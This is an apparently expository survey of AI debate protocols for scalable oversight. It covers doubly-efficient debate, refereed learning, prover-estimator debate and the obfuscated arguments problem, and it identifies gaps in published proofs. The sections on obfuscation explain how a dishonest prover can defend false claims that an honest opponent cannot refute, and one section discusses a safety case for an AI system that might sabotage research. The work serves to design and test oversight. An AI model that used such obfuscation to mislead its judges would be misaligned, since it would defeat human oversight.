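It follows that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of queries is at most proportional to log n, where n is the input length. The converse also holds if the verifier may use a polynomially long advice table that depends only on n. With so few queries, the verifier can reach only polynomially many places, so the provers can skip the rounds it never reads, and the table can list what the verifier does in each case.

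The number of queries cannot fall much below log₂ n if every bit of the input matters. Across all possible answers, a verifier that makes q yes-or-no queries can reach fewer than 2^q different positions, and these must include every input bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that randomness hardly helps, since a randomised verifier that errs at most a third of the time still needs about log₂ n − 3 queries. This doesn't contradict the result of Condon and colleagues, who let the verifier read the whole input and count only the bits it reads from the debate.

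Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that verification takes only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That figure is the lower limit, log₂ n, and their method needs somewhat more, depending on how hard the verdict is to compute. A circuit that uses a million input bits has about a million gates or more, so the method's upper bound is at least about 23 queries. The bound is 43 if the circuit's size grows with the square of the input length, and 63 if it grows with the cube, which are still small numbers. Proving that a particular problem needs many more queries than log₂ n would be difficult. For a problem in NP, showing that log₂ n + 6 queries are necessary would also show that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and nobody has proved a lower bound above about 5n for an explicit problem of this kind.

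A query here is a much smaller task than a human judgment. Most of the bits spell out Bob's pointer, which a person would read as a single line number, and one elementary check follows, so the burden on a person could be even lighter than the figure of 20 suggests. But the check concerns a gate in a known circuit, and the provers must first write out and inspect the whole calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries are needed when the verifier is a language model that the provers can't inspect, when the debate appeals to human values, or when the provers have limited computing power.

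### Choosing the better of two models

Checking a model's predictions against the truth can be expensive. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider someone who has to choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. To check a prediction, a laboratory may have to make the proteins, purify them and image them. The verifier, also called the learner, can run the models but not look inside them. Canetti and colleagues assume that one of the two provers helping it choose follows the protocol, while the other may do anything.

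The goal is to pick a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, except with a small probability β. This is hard when both models are very good. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about a trillion, all equally likely. The models disagree on 300 of them. The first is wrong on 100 of these and the second on 200, and both are right everywhere else. A learner that tests random inputs would find a disagreement about once in 3.7 billion tries.

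Only the disagreements matter for the comparison, so the learner samples from those:

1. *Count the disagreements.* One prover states how many there are and splits the total between the two halves of the range. The other picks a half with a wrong figure, as in the prime example. After 40 rounds the dispute is down to one input, on which the learner runs both models. The provers then swap roles.
2. *Draw a sample.* The learner picks a random number, say 217, and asks for the 217th disagreement in a fixed order. It runs both models on the input it receives to confirm that they disagree, and uses the counting game again to confirm that exactly 216 disagreements come before it.
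3. *Get the true values.* Both provers report the correct answer for each input in the sample. If they agree, the learner believes them, since one of them is honest. The first time they differ, it looks up the true answer itself, finds out who lied, and relies on the other prover from then on.
4. *Choose.* The learner picks the model with fewer errors in the sample.

The learner makes the random choice in step 2, so a dishonest prover cannot select inputs that make its preferred model look better. In the example, a sample of 101 disagreements lets the learner pick the better model with probability above 99%. The sample size depends on ε and β but not on how rare the disagreements are. The learner also needs at most one query to the ground truth, because a single lie is enough to identify the liar. If both provers told the same lie, the learner would believe them without making a query.

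Canetti and colleagues' proof of the last step assumes that exactly one model is wrong whenever the two disagree. This is true for yes-or-no answers, but with more possible answers both can be wrong. The method still works, because if one model's overall error rate is more than 1 + ε times the other's, their error rates on the disagreements differ by more than ε/(2 + ε), and the sample is large enough to detect that. When some errors are worse than others, Canetti and colleagues can guarantee only a factor of 3 + ε.

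They state that with a single prover, a learner would have to access the ground truth at almost every input to do comparably well. This is because a lone prover can leave out disagreements. Suppose it tries to make the second model win by naming only the 100 inputs on which the first is wrong. The models really do disagree on these inputs, and the true values confirm that the second is right on each. An honest prover would give the same list if the models disagreed nowhere else. To expose the lie, the learner has to find one of the 200 missing inputs among a trillion. If the prover had named one disagreement and left out two, the learner would have to search a large part of the range. A second prover knows where the missing inputs are, and the counting game lets it lead the learner to one of them in 40 rounds.

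Here the lone prover hides where the models disagree, so the learner has to run the models to search for disagreements. Looking up more true values would not help. A learner that could run both models on every input would find all the disagreements without any prover, and would then need only a modest sample of true values. The claim about the ground truth therefore cannot hold for such a learner, although the two-prover protocol still spares it an enormous search.

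The provers have to do that search instead. If they know nothing about the models, they may have to run both models on nearly every input. Canetti and colleagues show that even full access to the models' code would not make the search fast in general, because a protocol with efficient provers and an efficient learner could also solve 3-SAT, a problem that most theorists believe takes exponential time. The search is much smaller if each model depends on only a few input bits and the provers know which ones. With ten such bits per model, they have to try at most about a million combinations, however long the inputs are.

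## Doubly-efficient debate: provers with limited computing power

In the debate over a quantified formula, Alice can always defend a true claim if she finds the right value at each of her turns. With 300 variables there are more possible settings than atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows a general method that avoids most of the search. The theorem still holds because it allows her unlimited time, but a trained network has limited time. It may fail to find the winning move and lose a debate about a true claim, and we can't tell from the theorem how often this will happen.

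*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, ICML 2024) therefore limits the honest prover's computing power. As in ordinary debate, completeness assumes that Alice argues well for true claims, and soundness that Bob argues well against false ones. The protocol must now prescribe polynomial-time strategies for both, while a dishonest opponent may still have unlimited computing power. The completeness and soundness errors must each be below 1/2. The verifier must be much faster than the provers and may ask people only a few questions. The term "doubly efficient" comes from proofs with a single prover, which *How to Avoid Debate* extends to computations with an oracle.

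With the provers' computing power limited, the theorems cover a smaller class of problems. These are claims that a person with enough time could settle alone by working through a procedure of T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of the input and any step may call for human judgment. Debate reduces the number of steps the person has to examine.

The oracle is human judgment. The provers predict what people would answer, based on what they have learned, while the verifier asks actual people, so only the verifier's questions count as human labour. After training, the provers still debate, but nobody consults people. The system's answer stands unless Bob objects, so its reliability depends on how well Bob learned to find mistakes.

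### When every question has one answer

Suppose the client who ordered a program has a checklist of a million steps. Most are mechanical, but some require the client to judge whether an error message sounds friendly. Assume for now that the client always answers the same question the same way. Alice claims that the program passes. As in the debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for circuits, Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The verifier checks only that step against the earlier results it depends on, asking the client at most one question.

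If the program fails, any record that ends in "pass" contains a wrong step, which Bob finds by going through the checklist himself. He might point to step 614,203, where Alice recorded that "Bad file, try harder" sounds friendly. The verifier then asks the client about that message.

Both errors are zero if the published rules are slightly corrected. In those rules, the verifier accepts whenever the step that Bob names is right, so Alice could submit a correct record that ends in "fail", and Bob would find no mistake in it. The verifier also has to check that the last entry is "pass".

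If the verifier cannot pick out entries from a long record, the provers can use the halving game instead. Bob reruns the whole computation in the first round, half of it in the next, and so on, for a total of at most 2T steps. The verifier reads about log T memory states rather than a few entries.

### When people disagree

Different people judge the same error message differently. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model this by letting the oracle pick a person at random for each question, so every question has some probability of a "yes". Whether the checklist passes is therefore also random, and Alice claims that it passes with probability at least 2/3. If her claim is false, that probability is at most 1/3.

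Since any single answer may be plausible, Bob can no longer win by pointing to one. In the new protocol Alice states probabilities, and chance decides the answers. Each step goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability p that a random person would answer "yes".
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop the whole part.
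3. If the result is at most p, the record gets a "yes", otherwise a "no".
4. Bob may stop the debate. In that case the verifier puts this one question to r randomly chosen people. It accepts Alice's claim if the share who say "yes" is within 1/(4d) of p, and rejects it otherwise.

If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier accepts exactly when the last entry is "yes". The numbers d and r depend on how sensitive the checklist is to small errors.

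Suppose Alice states p = 0.75, Bob's copy supplies 0.7 and Alice's copy supplies 0.6. The sum is 1.3. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, which is below p, so the record gets a "yes". If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is uniformly random, however the other prover chose its number. The copies are isolated so that neither can see the other's number before choosing its own.

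Bob can see the outcome before he decides whether to stop, but if Alice's probability is accurate, the verifier will still side with her at least 98% of the time.

In the published rules, Alice enters the "yes" or "no" herself, and the verifier checks only her probability. She could state an accurate probability, enter the wrong answer and still win if Bob objected. The proof assumes that she enters the answer determined by the random number, so the rules have to enforce this. The code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) does so by having the protocol itself draw the answer at random, after Bob has accepted or rejected the probability. This also removes the need for two networks to produce good random numbers.

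That code is part of a proof checked with the proof assistant Lean. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the checked result covers the protocol's correctness, but it measures time only in oracle queries and leaves out memory. Its constants differ from those in the ICML paper.

### How sharply the result may react to small errors

The verifier can't detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can shift every one of them slightly in her favour. The theorem limits the effect by assuming that the checklist is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that on any input, if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ for every question, the probability of passing changes by at most Kδ.

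If the checklist picks one error message at random and asks one person about it, K is 1. If it instead asks about 100 messages and passes the program when the number of "yes" answers is odd, K is much larger. The program never passes if everybody says "no" to every message, but it passes with probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 43%, if each message has a 1% chance of a "yes". A change of 0.01 in the chance of a "yes" therefore changes the chance of passing by about 0.43, so K is at least 43, and smaller changes show that it is about 100. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that such a result is hardly meaningful anyway, because one mistaken answer reverses it.

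More natural procedures can be just as fragile. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If exactly 50 do, a single error overturns the result, and K is 50. If 66 do, overturning the result takes 17 errors, and K is a little under 3. But K has to cover every possible input, so a single possible input with a 50-paper majority makes K 50 for the whole procedure.

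This is a problem for the ICML paper's motivating example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If people are nearly unanimous about each of 100 clauses and the contract passes only if every clause does, K is close to 100, and it grows with the length of the contract. The procedure can avoid this by asking many people about each clause and taking the majority answer. If it asks 1,001 people per clause, and at least 90% of the population would give the same answer about each clause, K is at most 3. The provers carry out the extra steps, and the verifier still checks only one step. A majority vote helps much less for clauses on which people split almost evenly.

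The Lipschitz condition must also be read more broadly than published. The proof treats Alice's shaded probabilities as the answers of a single, slightly different oracle. Such an oracle has one probability for each question, but Alice can state a different probability each time the same question comes up.

Suppose a procedure asks six million random people the same question, on which opinion is evenly split, and accepts if the odd-numbered people give at least 2,500 more "yes" answers than the even-numbered people. It accepts about 2% of the time. Changing the probability of "yes" equally for everyone hardly raises this, so K is below 1. With K set to 1, Alice can add 1/1,200 to the probability on odd steps and subtract 1/1,200 on even steps, and the verifier's check will let this pass at least 98% of the time. The expected lead rises from 0 to 5,000, and the verifier accepts the false claim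 with a probability of about 98%. Letting the probabilities vary from step to step when calculating K fixes the problem, and puts K above 1,000 in this case. Irving's code seems to avoid the problem because each step depends on the whole record so far and no question recurs.

### Completeness, soundness and costs

The theorem limits both errors to 2/5 when d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192d² log 100. For a true claim, the procedure passes with probability at least 2/3. Alice's honest estimation errors can lower this by at most K/d, or 1/150. She also has a 2% chance of misjudging some probability by more than the rules allow. If Bob stops the debate, the verifier's sample has a 2% chance of misleading it. The verifier therefore accepts with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.63. For a false claim, it accepts with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, or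 2/5.

In the table, T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question. Each entry is an upper bound, up to a constant factor.

| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Human judgments | Completeness error | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving | T log T | S log T | constant | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed answers, Bob names a step | T log T | l log T | constant | 0 | 0 |
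| Noisy answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Errors of 2/5 are low enough for training, which only requires that an honest prover win more often than it loses. To rely on a verdict, one has to repeat the debate and take a majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 700 independent runs bring both errors below one in a million.

### Twenty million judgments

The number of judgments does not depend on T, which is the main achievement of the theorem. But the constant is large. For K = 1, d is 150 and

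r = 192 × 150² × log 100 = 4,320,000 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The logarithm is natural, as the proof's error bounds require. The verifier needs this many people because it must measure opinion on the disputed question to within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. For K = 3, it needs about 179 million people.

The verifier needs these judgments only if Bob stops the debate, but a designer has to plan for that. The alternative is to carry out the procedure with real people making the judgments. One such run uses at most T judgments and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3, slightly better than the 3/5 that the debate guarantees. So for K = 1, the protocol saves human labour only if the procedure calls for more than about 20 million judgments. In general, K² has to be much smaller than T.

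The constants can be improved. The proof uses a weaker bound on sampling errors than Hoeffding's inequality, which would reduce the number of people needed to a sixth, about 3.3 million. Setting d to 20K instead of 150K lets Alice shade her probabilities more, but by the same argument the completeness error is still at most 0.41 and the soundness error at most 0.45, so the system remains valid. With both changes, a disputed step for K = 1 takes about 59,000 judgments, still far more than the one question needed when people always agree.

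The provers need even more computation. An honest prover that estimates probabilities by sampling its own predictions needs 192d² log(100T) samples for each step. If K is 1 and the procedure has a million steps, that is about 80 million samples per step and 80 trillion in total. A network that could state each probability directly would avoid the sampling, but those probabilities would have to be as accurate as the sampled estimates.

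### What the honest prover must still be able to do

For K = 1, the honest prover has to predict at every step what share of people would answer "yes", with an error of at most 1/1,200. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that this may assume AI systems know too much about human judgment, and they leave open whether predictions that are only approximately correct would be enough.

The protocol also takes human judgment as the standard of truth. If 75% of people would approve a step that is wrong, an honest Alice states 0.75, and the verifier's survey confirms that figure. The model accounts for random disagreement but not for errors that most people share. Another open problem in 2024 was whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a guarantee about the verdict does not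 limit what else the transcript conveys to its reader.

Sometimes the procedure is not given in advance. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn and leave Alice to propose and justify a plan for reviewing the studies. The theorems extend to this case. Alice first states her plan and its justification, and the debate then covers checking both and carrying out the plan. But the time limit on the honest prover applies only once it has the plan. Finding a good plan may take much longer, and Alice will lose if she fails to find one, even if her claim is true.

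The most restrictive requirement is that the whole human-checkable record be short enough to write out. For example, there is no known short record, in general, for the claim that a program works on every input of a given length. Without a short record, the theorem guarantees neither that an honest Alice can win nor that an honest Bob can expose a lie.

A record can also be too long even when its length is polynomial. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that solves a problem with learned shortcuts that people cannot follow. Human judgment is a kind of computation, so under a common assumption about computers, the solution can be rewritten in steps that people can judge and be only polynomially longer. But if the system takes 10,000 steps and the human version takes the cube of that, the record has a trillion entries. Checking a shortcut learned from data might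 mean going through a large part of the training data. The honest prover's running time is then close to T for the human version, although the system found its answer in far less time.

Li and colleagues say that doubly-efficient debate solves a more limited class of problems than later protocols do. An obvious extension lets Alice use steps that people can't judge and has her break one down only when Bob disputes it. But Bob may be sure that one of the steps is false without knowing which one to dispute.

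## Prover-estimator debate and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *recursive debate*, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he disputes, and Alice splits that one in turn. The judge decides only the last and simplest subclaim, and whoever is right about it wins. Nobody writes out the whole argument, so it can be far longer than the records that doubly-efficient debate requires. But at every split, Bob has to know which subclaim is false.

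In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the honest debater often fails to expose a flawed argument. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easier physics question wrong. They changed the rules several times to stop debaters from evading questions or shifting the meaning of words, but no change solved the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose conclusion both sides know to be wrong, although neither knows which step is at fault. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

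### A number that must have factors

If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Tests of this kind are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor them.

Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that this number is prime. She has to rule out factors only up to its square root, so she splits that range into two parts that are about equally likely to contain the smaller prime, and claims that neither part contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false, but he has to guess which. If he guesses wrong once, he is disputing a true claim, and Alice wins. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,000 rounds, and his chance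 of guessing right even 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Here soundness fails, because an honest Bob with limited computing power loses to a false claim. With unlimited power he would factor the number and win. The judge could let Bob win by objecting that the argument must have a flaw somewhere. But then completeness fails, because a dishonest Bob can make the same objection to a long correct argument, and an honest Alice cannot show the judge that every step holds.

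In this example a judge might still tell the two cases apart, since checking a proof that a primality test works is much easier than factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in their physics arguments. Two correct arguments each contained around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims. Barnes and Christiano's evidence is a handful of worked examples, though, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

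They also give a recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can split each of them the same way with a new statement, so 20 levels produce about a million subclaims, of which one is false. The recipe works only if neither player can tell whether the statements she picks are true.

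Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which are roughly those with an argument the debaters could write out in full for checking. The alternative is an argument so robust that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Estimates instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol for such robust arguments. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. When a round starts, he has already given a probability for the current claim.

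1. Alice says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. The protocol draws an answer to each subclaim at random, using Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule combines the answers into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability, times the weight of the round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
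6. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the drawn result. The weight is 1 in that round and shrinks by a factor of r with each earlier round. Alice also answers the main question at the start and receives a very small reward if her answer matches a draw from Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice claims that a program works. She gives five independent pieces of evidence, all sound, and the rule is that the program works if at least three hold up. One round comes before the judge's round, and r is 0.025, so the initial reward is r², or 0.000625. The table shows what an honest Alice receives on average.

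| Bob's estimate for the program | Bob's estimate for each piece | Initial reward | First round | Judge's round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0170 | 0 | 0.0172 |
| 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | −0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.6001 |

In the second row, Bob underrates the program but is truthful about the evidence. Alice has said "too low", the result is always 1, and she receives 0.025 × (1 − 0.32). In the third row, he underrates the evidence as well. If each of the five pieces is sound with probability 0.4, a majority is sound with probability 0.317, which fits his estimate for the program, so he loses nothing in the first round. But Alice then picks any piece and says "too low", the judge finds it sound, and she receives 1 − 0.4. The longer Bob keeps up a false estimate, the more he loses, so his best option is to be truthful from the start.

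### Which arguments are stable

The example works because a large error about the program requires large errors about the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *(ε, ρ)-stable* if the probability that the combined result is 1 is off by less than ρε whenever each of Bob's probabilities is within ε of the correct answer to its subclaim. Since ρ is below 1, errors shrink as they move up the tree. These two numbers also determine r, which is ε(1 − ρ)/4. Stability concerns errors in Bob's estimates and is different from robustness to wrong answers from the oracle.

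With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, as in the table, the limit is 10%. If Bob puts each of the five sound pieces at 0.8, a majority fails with probability 5.8%, so the argument is stable. If the program works only when all five pieces hold, the result is off by 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the argument is unstable. Even with only two pieces that must both hold, the result is off by 36%. In general, an argument in which two or more true steps all have to hold is unstable for every choice of ε. This rules out the halving game as it stands, since a computation is correct only if both halves are.

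An honest Alice needs stability because Bob could otherwise spread a large error across many small ones. If her claim rests on 100 true steps, he can assign a probability of 37% to the claim and 99% to each step. These probabilities are consistent, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, and the only error she can point to in any one step is 0.01.

But 99% is also the sensible estimate when Alice is lying and one of the 100 steps is false, if neither player knows which one. If she picks a step and says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain from saying "too high" is also zero. So the estimates that protect Bob against obfuscated arguments also let him underrate honest ones that depend on many steps.

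As with the clauses of the legal contract, Alice can make an argument stable by supporting each step with a majority vote. If ten steps must all hold, and each is supported by 13 independent pieces of evidence that are each correct with probability 0.8, then a given vote fails with probability 0.7%. The probability that at least one of the ten votes fails is about 7%, which is under the limit. A deeper debate needs much more evidence. With five pieces per vote and four levels of votes, each basic question needs 5⁴, or 625, independent pieces. The protocol cannot check that they are independent. If they all derive from one faulty measurement, the votes agree on a wrong answer, so this repair makes safety depend on the evidence being independent.

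### What the theorems promise

Both theorems bound Alice's average payoff rather than the completeness and soundness errors defined earlier, because the debate ends in a score instead of a verdict. Let n be the length of the question, q the number of subclaims per split, and d the number of rounds before the judge's round. The parameters are chosen so that the initial reward is 1/n.

The completeness result assumes that, on most questions, a stable argument exists and one of Alice's available strategies correctly answers the main question and every subclaim. Alice then has an honest strategy that earns her at least (1 − ε)/n on those questions, however much computing power Bob has.

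The soundness result is that for every strategy Alice uses and every margin η > 0, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P/n + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob is a circuit that can run Alice's strategy at each gate, and its size is at most proportional to q·2^(2q)·n·d²/η². Soundness does not require stability.

So if Alice lies on every question, she earns almost nothing, while honesty would earn her close to 1/n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that if the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium in which she commits first.

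Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by an amount that depends on the size of the circuit. The equilibrium result requires η to be about ε/n, so the computation needed for his estimates grows with n³. This is less than it takes to go through a written record of n^c steps only if c is above 3. The result also applies only if ε is below 1/4. In the construction, q is on the order of (8/ε)^c, so it exceeds 32,000, and 2^(2q) has nearly 20,000 digits. This factor does not grow with n, so in theory the protocol still saves computation on sufficiently long questions, but no real debate could carry out that much computation.

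The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by *online gradient descent*, which starts with uninformative estimates, finds a test by which Alice could tell them from the truth, corrects them and repeats. Few corrections are needed, but each one requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that this is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

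### A gap in the soundness proof

The published rules let Bob's estimate for one subclaim depend on the answers drawn for earlier ones, but the judge later compares that estimate with whether the subclaim is actually true. Suppose a claim is false because exactly one of its two parts is false and both must hold, but neither player can tell which part is false. Bob gives the claim probability 0. To stay consistent, he gives the first part probability 1/2 and says that the second is true exactly when the first is false.

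Once the protocol has drawn an answer for the first part, Bob's estimate for the second is either 0 or 1, although the second part is true half the time. Alice picks that estimate, says "too low" to a 0 and "too high" to a 1, and gains 1/2 on average when the judge checks it. The proof doesn't account for this because it uses the true answers instead of the drawn ones to work out which estimate Alice attacks.

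Bob can defend himself by assigning probability 1/2 to each part, regardless of the draw, and 1/4 to the whole claim. A lying Alice then keeps a quarter of the initial reward, although the theorem allows her almost none. Other rules for combining answers are worse for him. For example, suppose there are ten pairs of subclaims, and the main claim holds if the two answers agree in at least one pair. If exactly one subclaim in each pair is true and nobody knows which, the main claim is false, but the same defence gives it a probability of 99.9%, and Alice keeps nearly the whole reward. So the published proof does not establish that honesty always earns more reward than obfuscation.

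### Objections and replies

After Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the formal work but replied that it does not solve the examples in her original report and that the paper's title was a bit misleading. She had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. Soundness alone is easy, since a judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to accept long honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the stability requirement excludes those in which every step has to be right. Irving agreed with her assessment.

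Whether most true claims have stable arguments is therefore an empirical question, and nobody has good data on it. Barnes thought her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, and her recipe for obfuscation might not work for arbitrary claims. But UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For instance, Alice may first have to spell out what a vague question means, and if she gets that wrong, later evidence won't help. The theorems assume that everyone already knows the answers to such steps.

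An honest Alice also has to know the answer to every subclaim and, in each round, find the one where Bob's estimate is furthest off. Suppose she is right about only 80% of the subclaims she believes. If Bob gives each of them a probability of 0.8, she gains nothing on average by saying "too low", even though most of them are true. An expert who reached the right conclusion by intuition may be in this position. UK AISI lists weakening this requirement as an open problem.

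As in ordinary debate, the players also have to be about equally strong. When another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics. Letting Bob read Alice's reasoning might help keep them equally strong.

Bob can also no longer argue. In the original debate, he could say that the program crashes on empty files and point to the line. Now he only assigns probabilities to the claims Alice makes. If she never mentions empty files, he can lower his estimate for "these tests cover every case", but he cannot show the judge the crash. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this loss. It remains open whether a protocol can restore counterarguments and cross-examination without allowing obfuscation again.

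### Sampling instead of estimating

Li and colleagues proposed a different protocol in October 2026, in which Bob makes no estimates. Alice answers every subclaim, and Bob picks one subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities that depend on the rule that combines the answers. The argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, σ, is the smallest number for which some choice of probabilities gives Bob at least a 1/σ chance of picking a subclaim that Alice answered wrongly, whichever set of wrong answers changed the result. Alice loses at once if σ exceeds an agreed limit.

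In the earlier example of a majority among 99 papers, if Alice says that 66 support the claim when a majority does not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If the claim required all 99 papers to support it, one paper that didn't would make it false, and Bob's chance of finding the error could fall to 1/99.

With d splits, Bob exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/σ^d. For σ = 4 and five splits, this probability is at least 1 in 1,024. The full tree has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final questions. An honest Alice who has such an argument and knows the answers always wins, so a single run is a valid proof system with a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of up to 0.999. If the judge accepts only when Alice wins every run, about 14,000 runs bring the soundness error below one in a million.

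This guarantee holds for each individual claim, and Bob can follow the same strategy whatever Alice does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee is an average over questions, and the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train but report no experiments. They describe stability and low sensitivity as equivalent, which is not literally true. Two claims that must both hold are unstable for every ε, but their sensitivity is only 2, so the new protocol can still use them.

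They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. If an argument has d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least σ, and all the final questions are distinct, a checker needs on the order of σ^d queries to be reliably right, even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. For an argument with five levels in which 100 subclaims must hold at each split, that means about 10 billion queries. Obfuscation therefore remains unsolved for fragile arguments. Getting around the bound would require something other than queries, and Li and colleagues suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes similarly hopes for a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would find any flaw in it.

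### Stability in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to show that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that the system rarely errs at such an equilibrium, that the error rate stays low during deployment, and that the remaining errors are tolerable in that setting. The second claim relies on prover-estimator debate and therefore on stability. An average guarantee suits this plan because the plan covers only settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

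Buhl and colleagues say that safety does not directly depend on stability, because the protocol returns no answer to questions without a stable argument. In the published protocol, however, Alice always answers the main question. The theorem guarantees only that her average payoff will be low if she often lies, so a developer could tell from a low average that training had failed, but not which answers to discard. UK AISI, where most of the team behind the safety case worked, says that for problems with no perfect answer, "the debate could output anything".

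## One untrusted prover checked by sampling

Every form of debate relies on a second prover that can and does argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi ask whether the verifier can instead question a single untrusted prover. Shamir's theorem already shows that this is possible for fully formal computations. But his proof fails when some steps require human judgment, so a single prover can replace debate only under further conditions.

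### Where Shamir's proof needs an answer that nobody can give

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. These formulas give the usual truth values when a and b are 0 or 1, and they can also be evaluated at other numbers. To keep the numbers small, the parties calculate with remainders modulo a prime, here 101. These remainders form a *finite field*.

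Suppose the prover claims that "a or b" is true for all four settings of a and b, although it is true for only three. Checking every setting would take too long with many variables, so the verifier proceeds like this:

1. The prover states how the total depends on a, in a formula that must describe a straight line. The true formula is a + 1, which gives 1 for a = 0 and 2 for a = 1. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends 2a + 1.
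2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5. The prover's formula now gives a total of 11, but the true total is 6.
3. The prover states how this total depends on b. The true formula is 5 − 4b. To reach 11, the prover sends 5 + b.
4. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 7, for which the prover's formula gives 12. It puts a = 5 and b = 7 into a + b − ab, gets −23, which equals 78 modulo 101, and rejects.

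Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the lie survives each random choice with probability at most 1/101. The verifier can make this probability as small as it likes by using a larger prime. Shamir's proof extends the method to all of PSPACE.

Now replace "a or b" with the client's opinion of an error message, where a is 1 if the message apologises and b is 1 if it names the faulty line. The client can judge the four possible messages. But in the last step the verifier would have to ask about a message with a = 5 and b = 7, and no such message exists. A formula can extend the client's four answers to that point, but computing its value there requires all four answers, and with 40 features it would require a trillion. If the client made up a number instead, it would almost certainly not match the formula, and the check would fail even for an honest prover.

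The theorem fails for an oracle by Fortnow and Sipser, and in 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues showed that it fails for almost every oracle that answers at random. It holds if the parties can also query a *low-degree extension* of the oracle, which is a polynomial of low degree that agrees with the oracle on all ordinary questions. Guan and colleagues describe this by saying that the theorem does not relativise but does *algebrise*.

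### How far the relativisation heuristic binds

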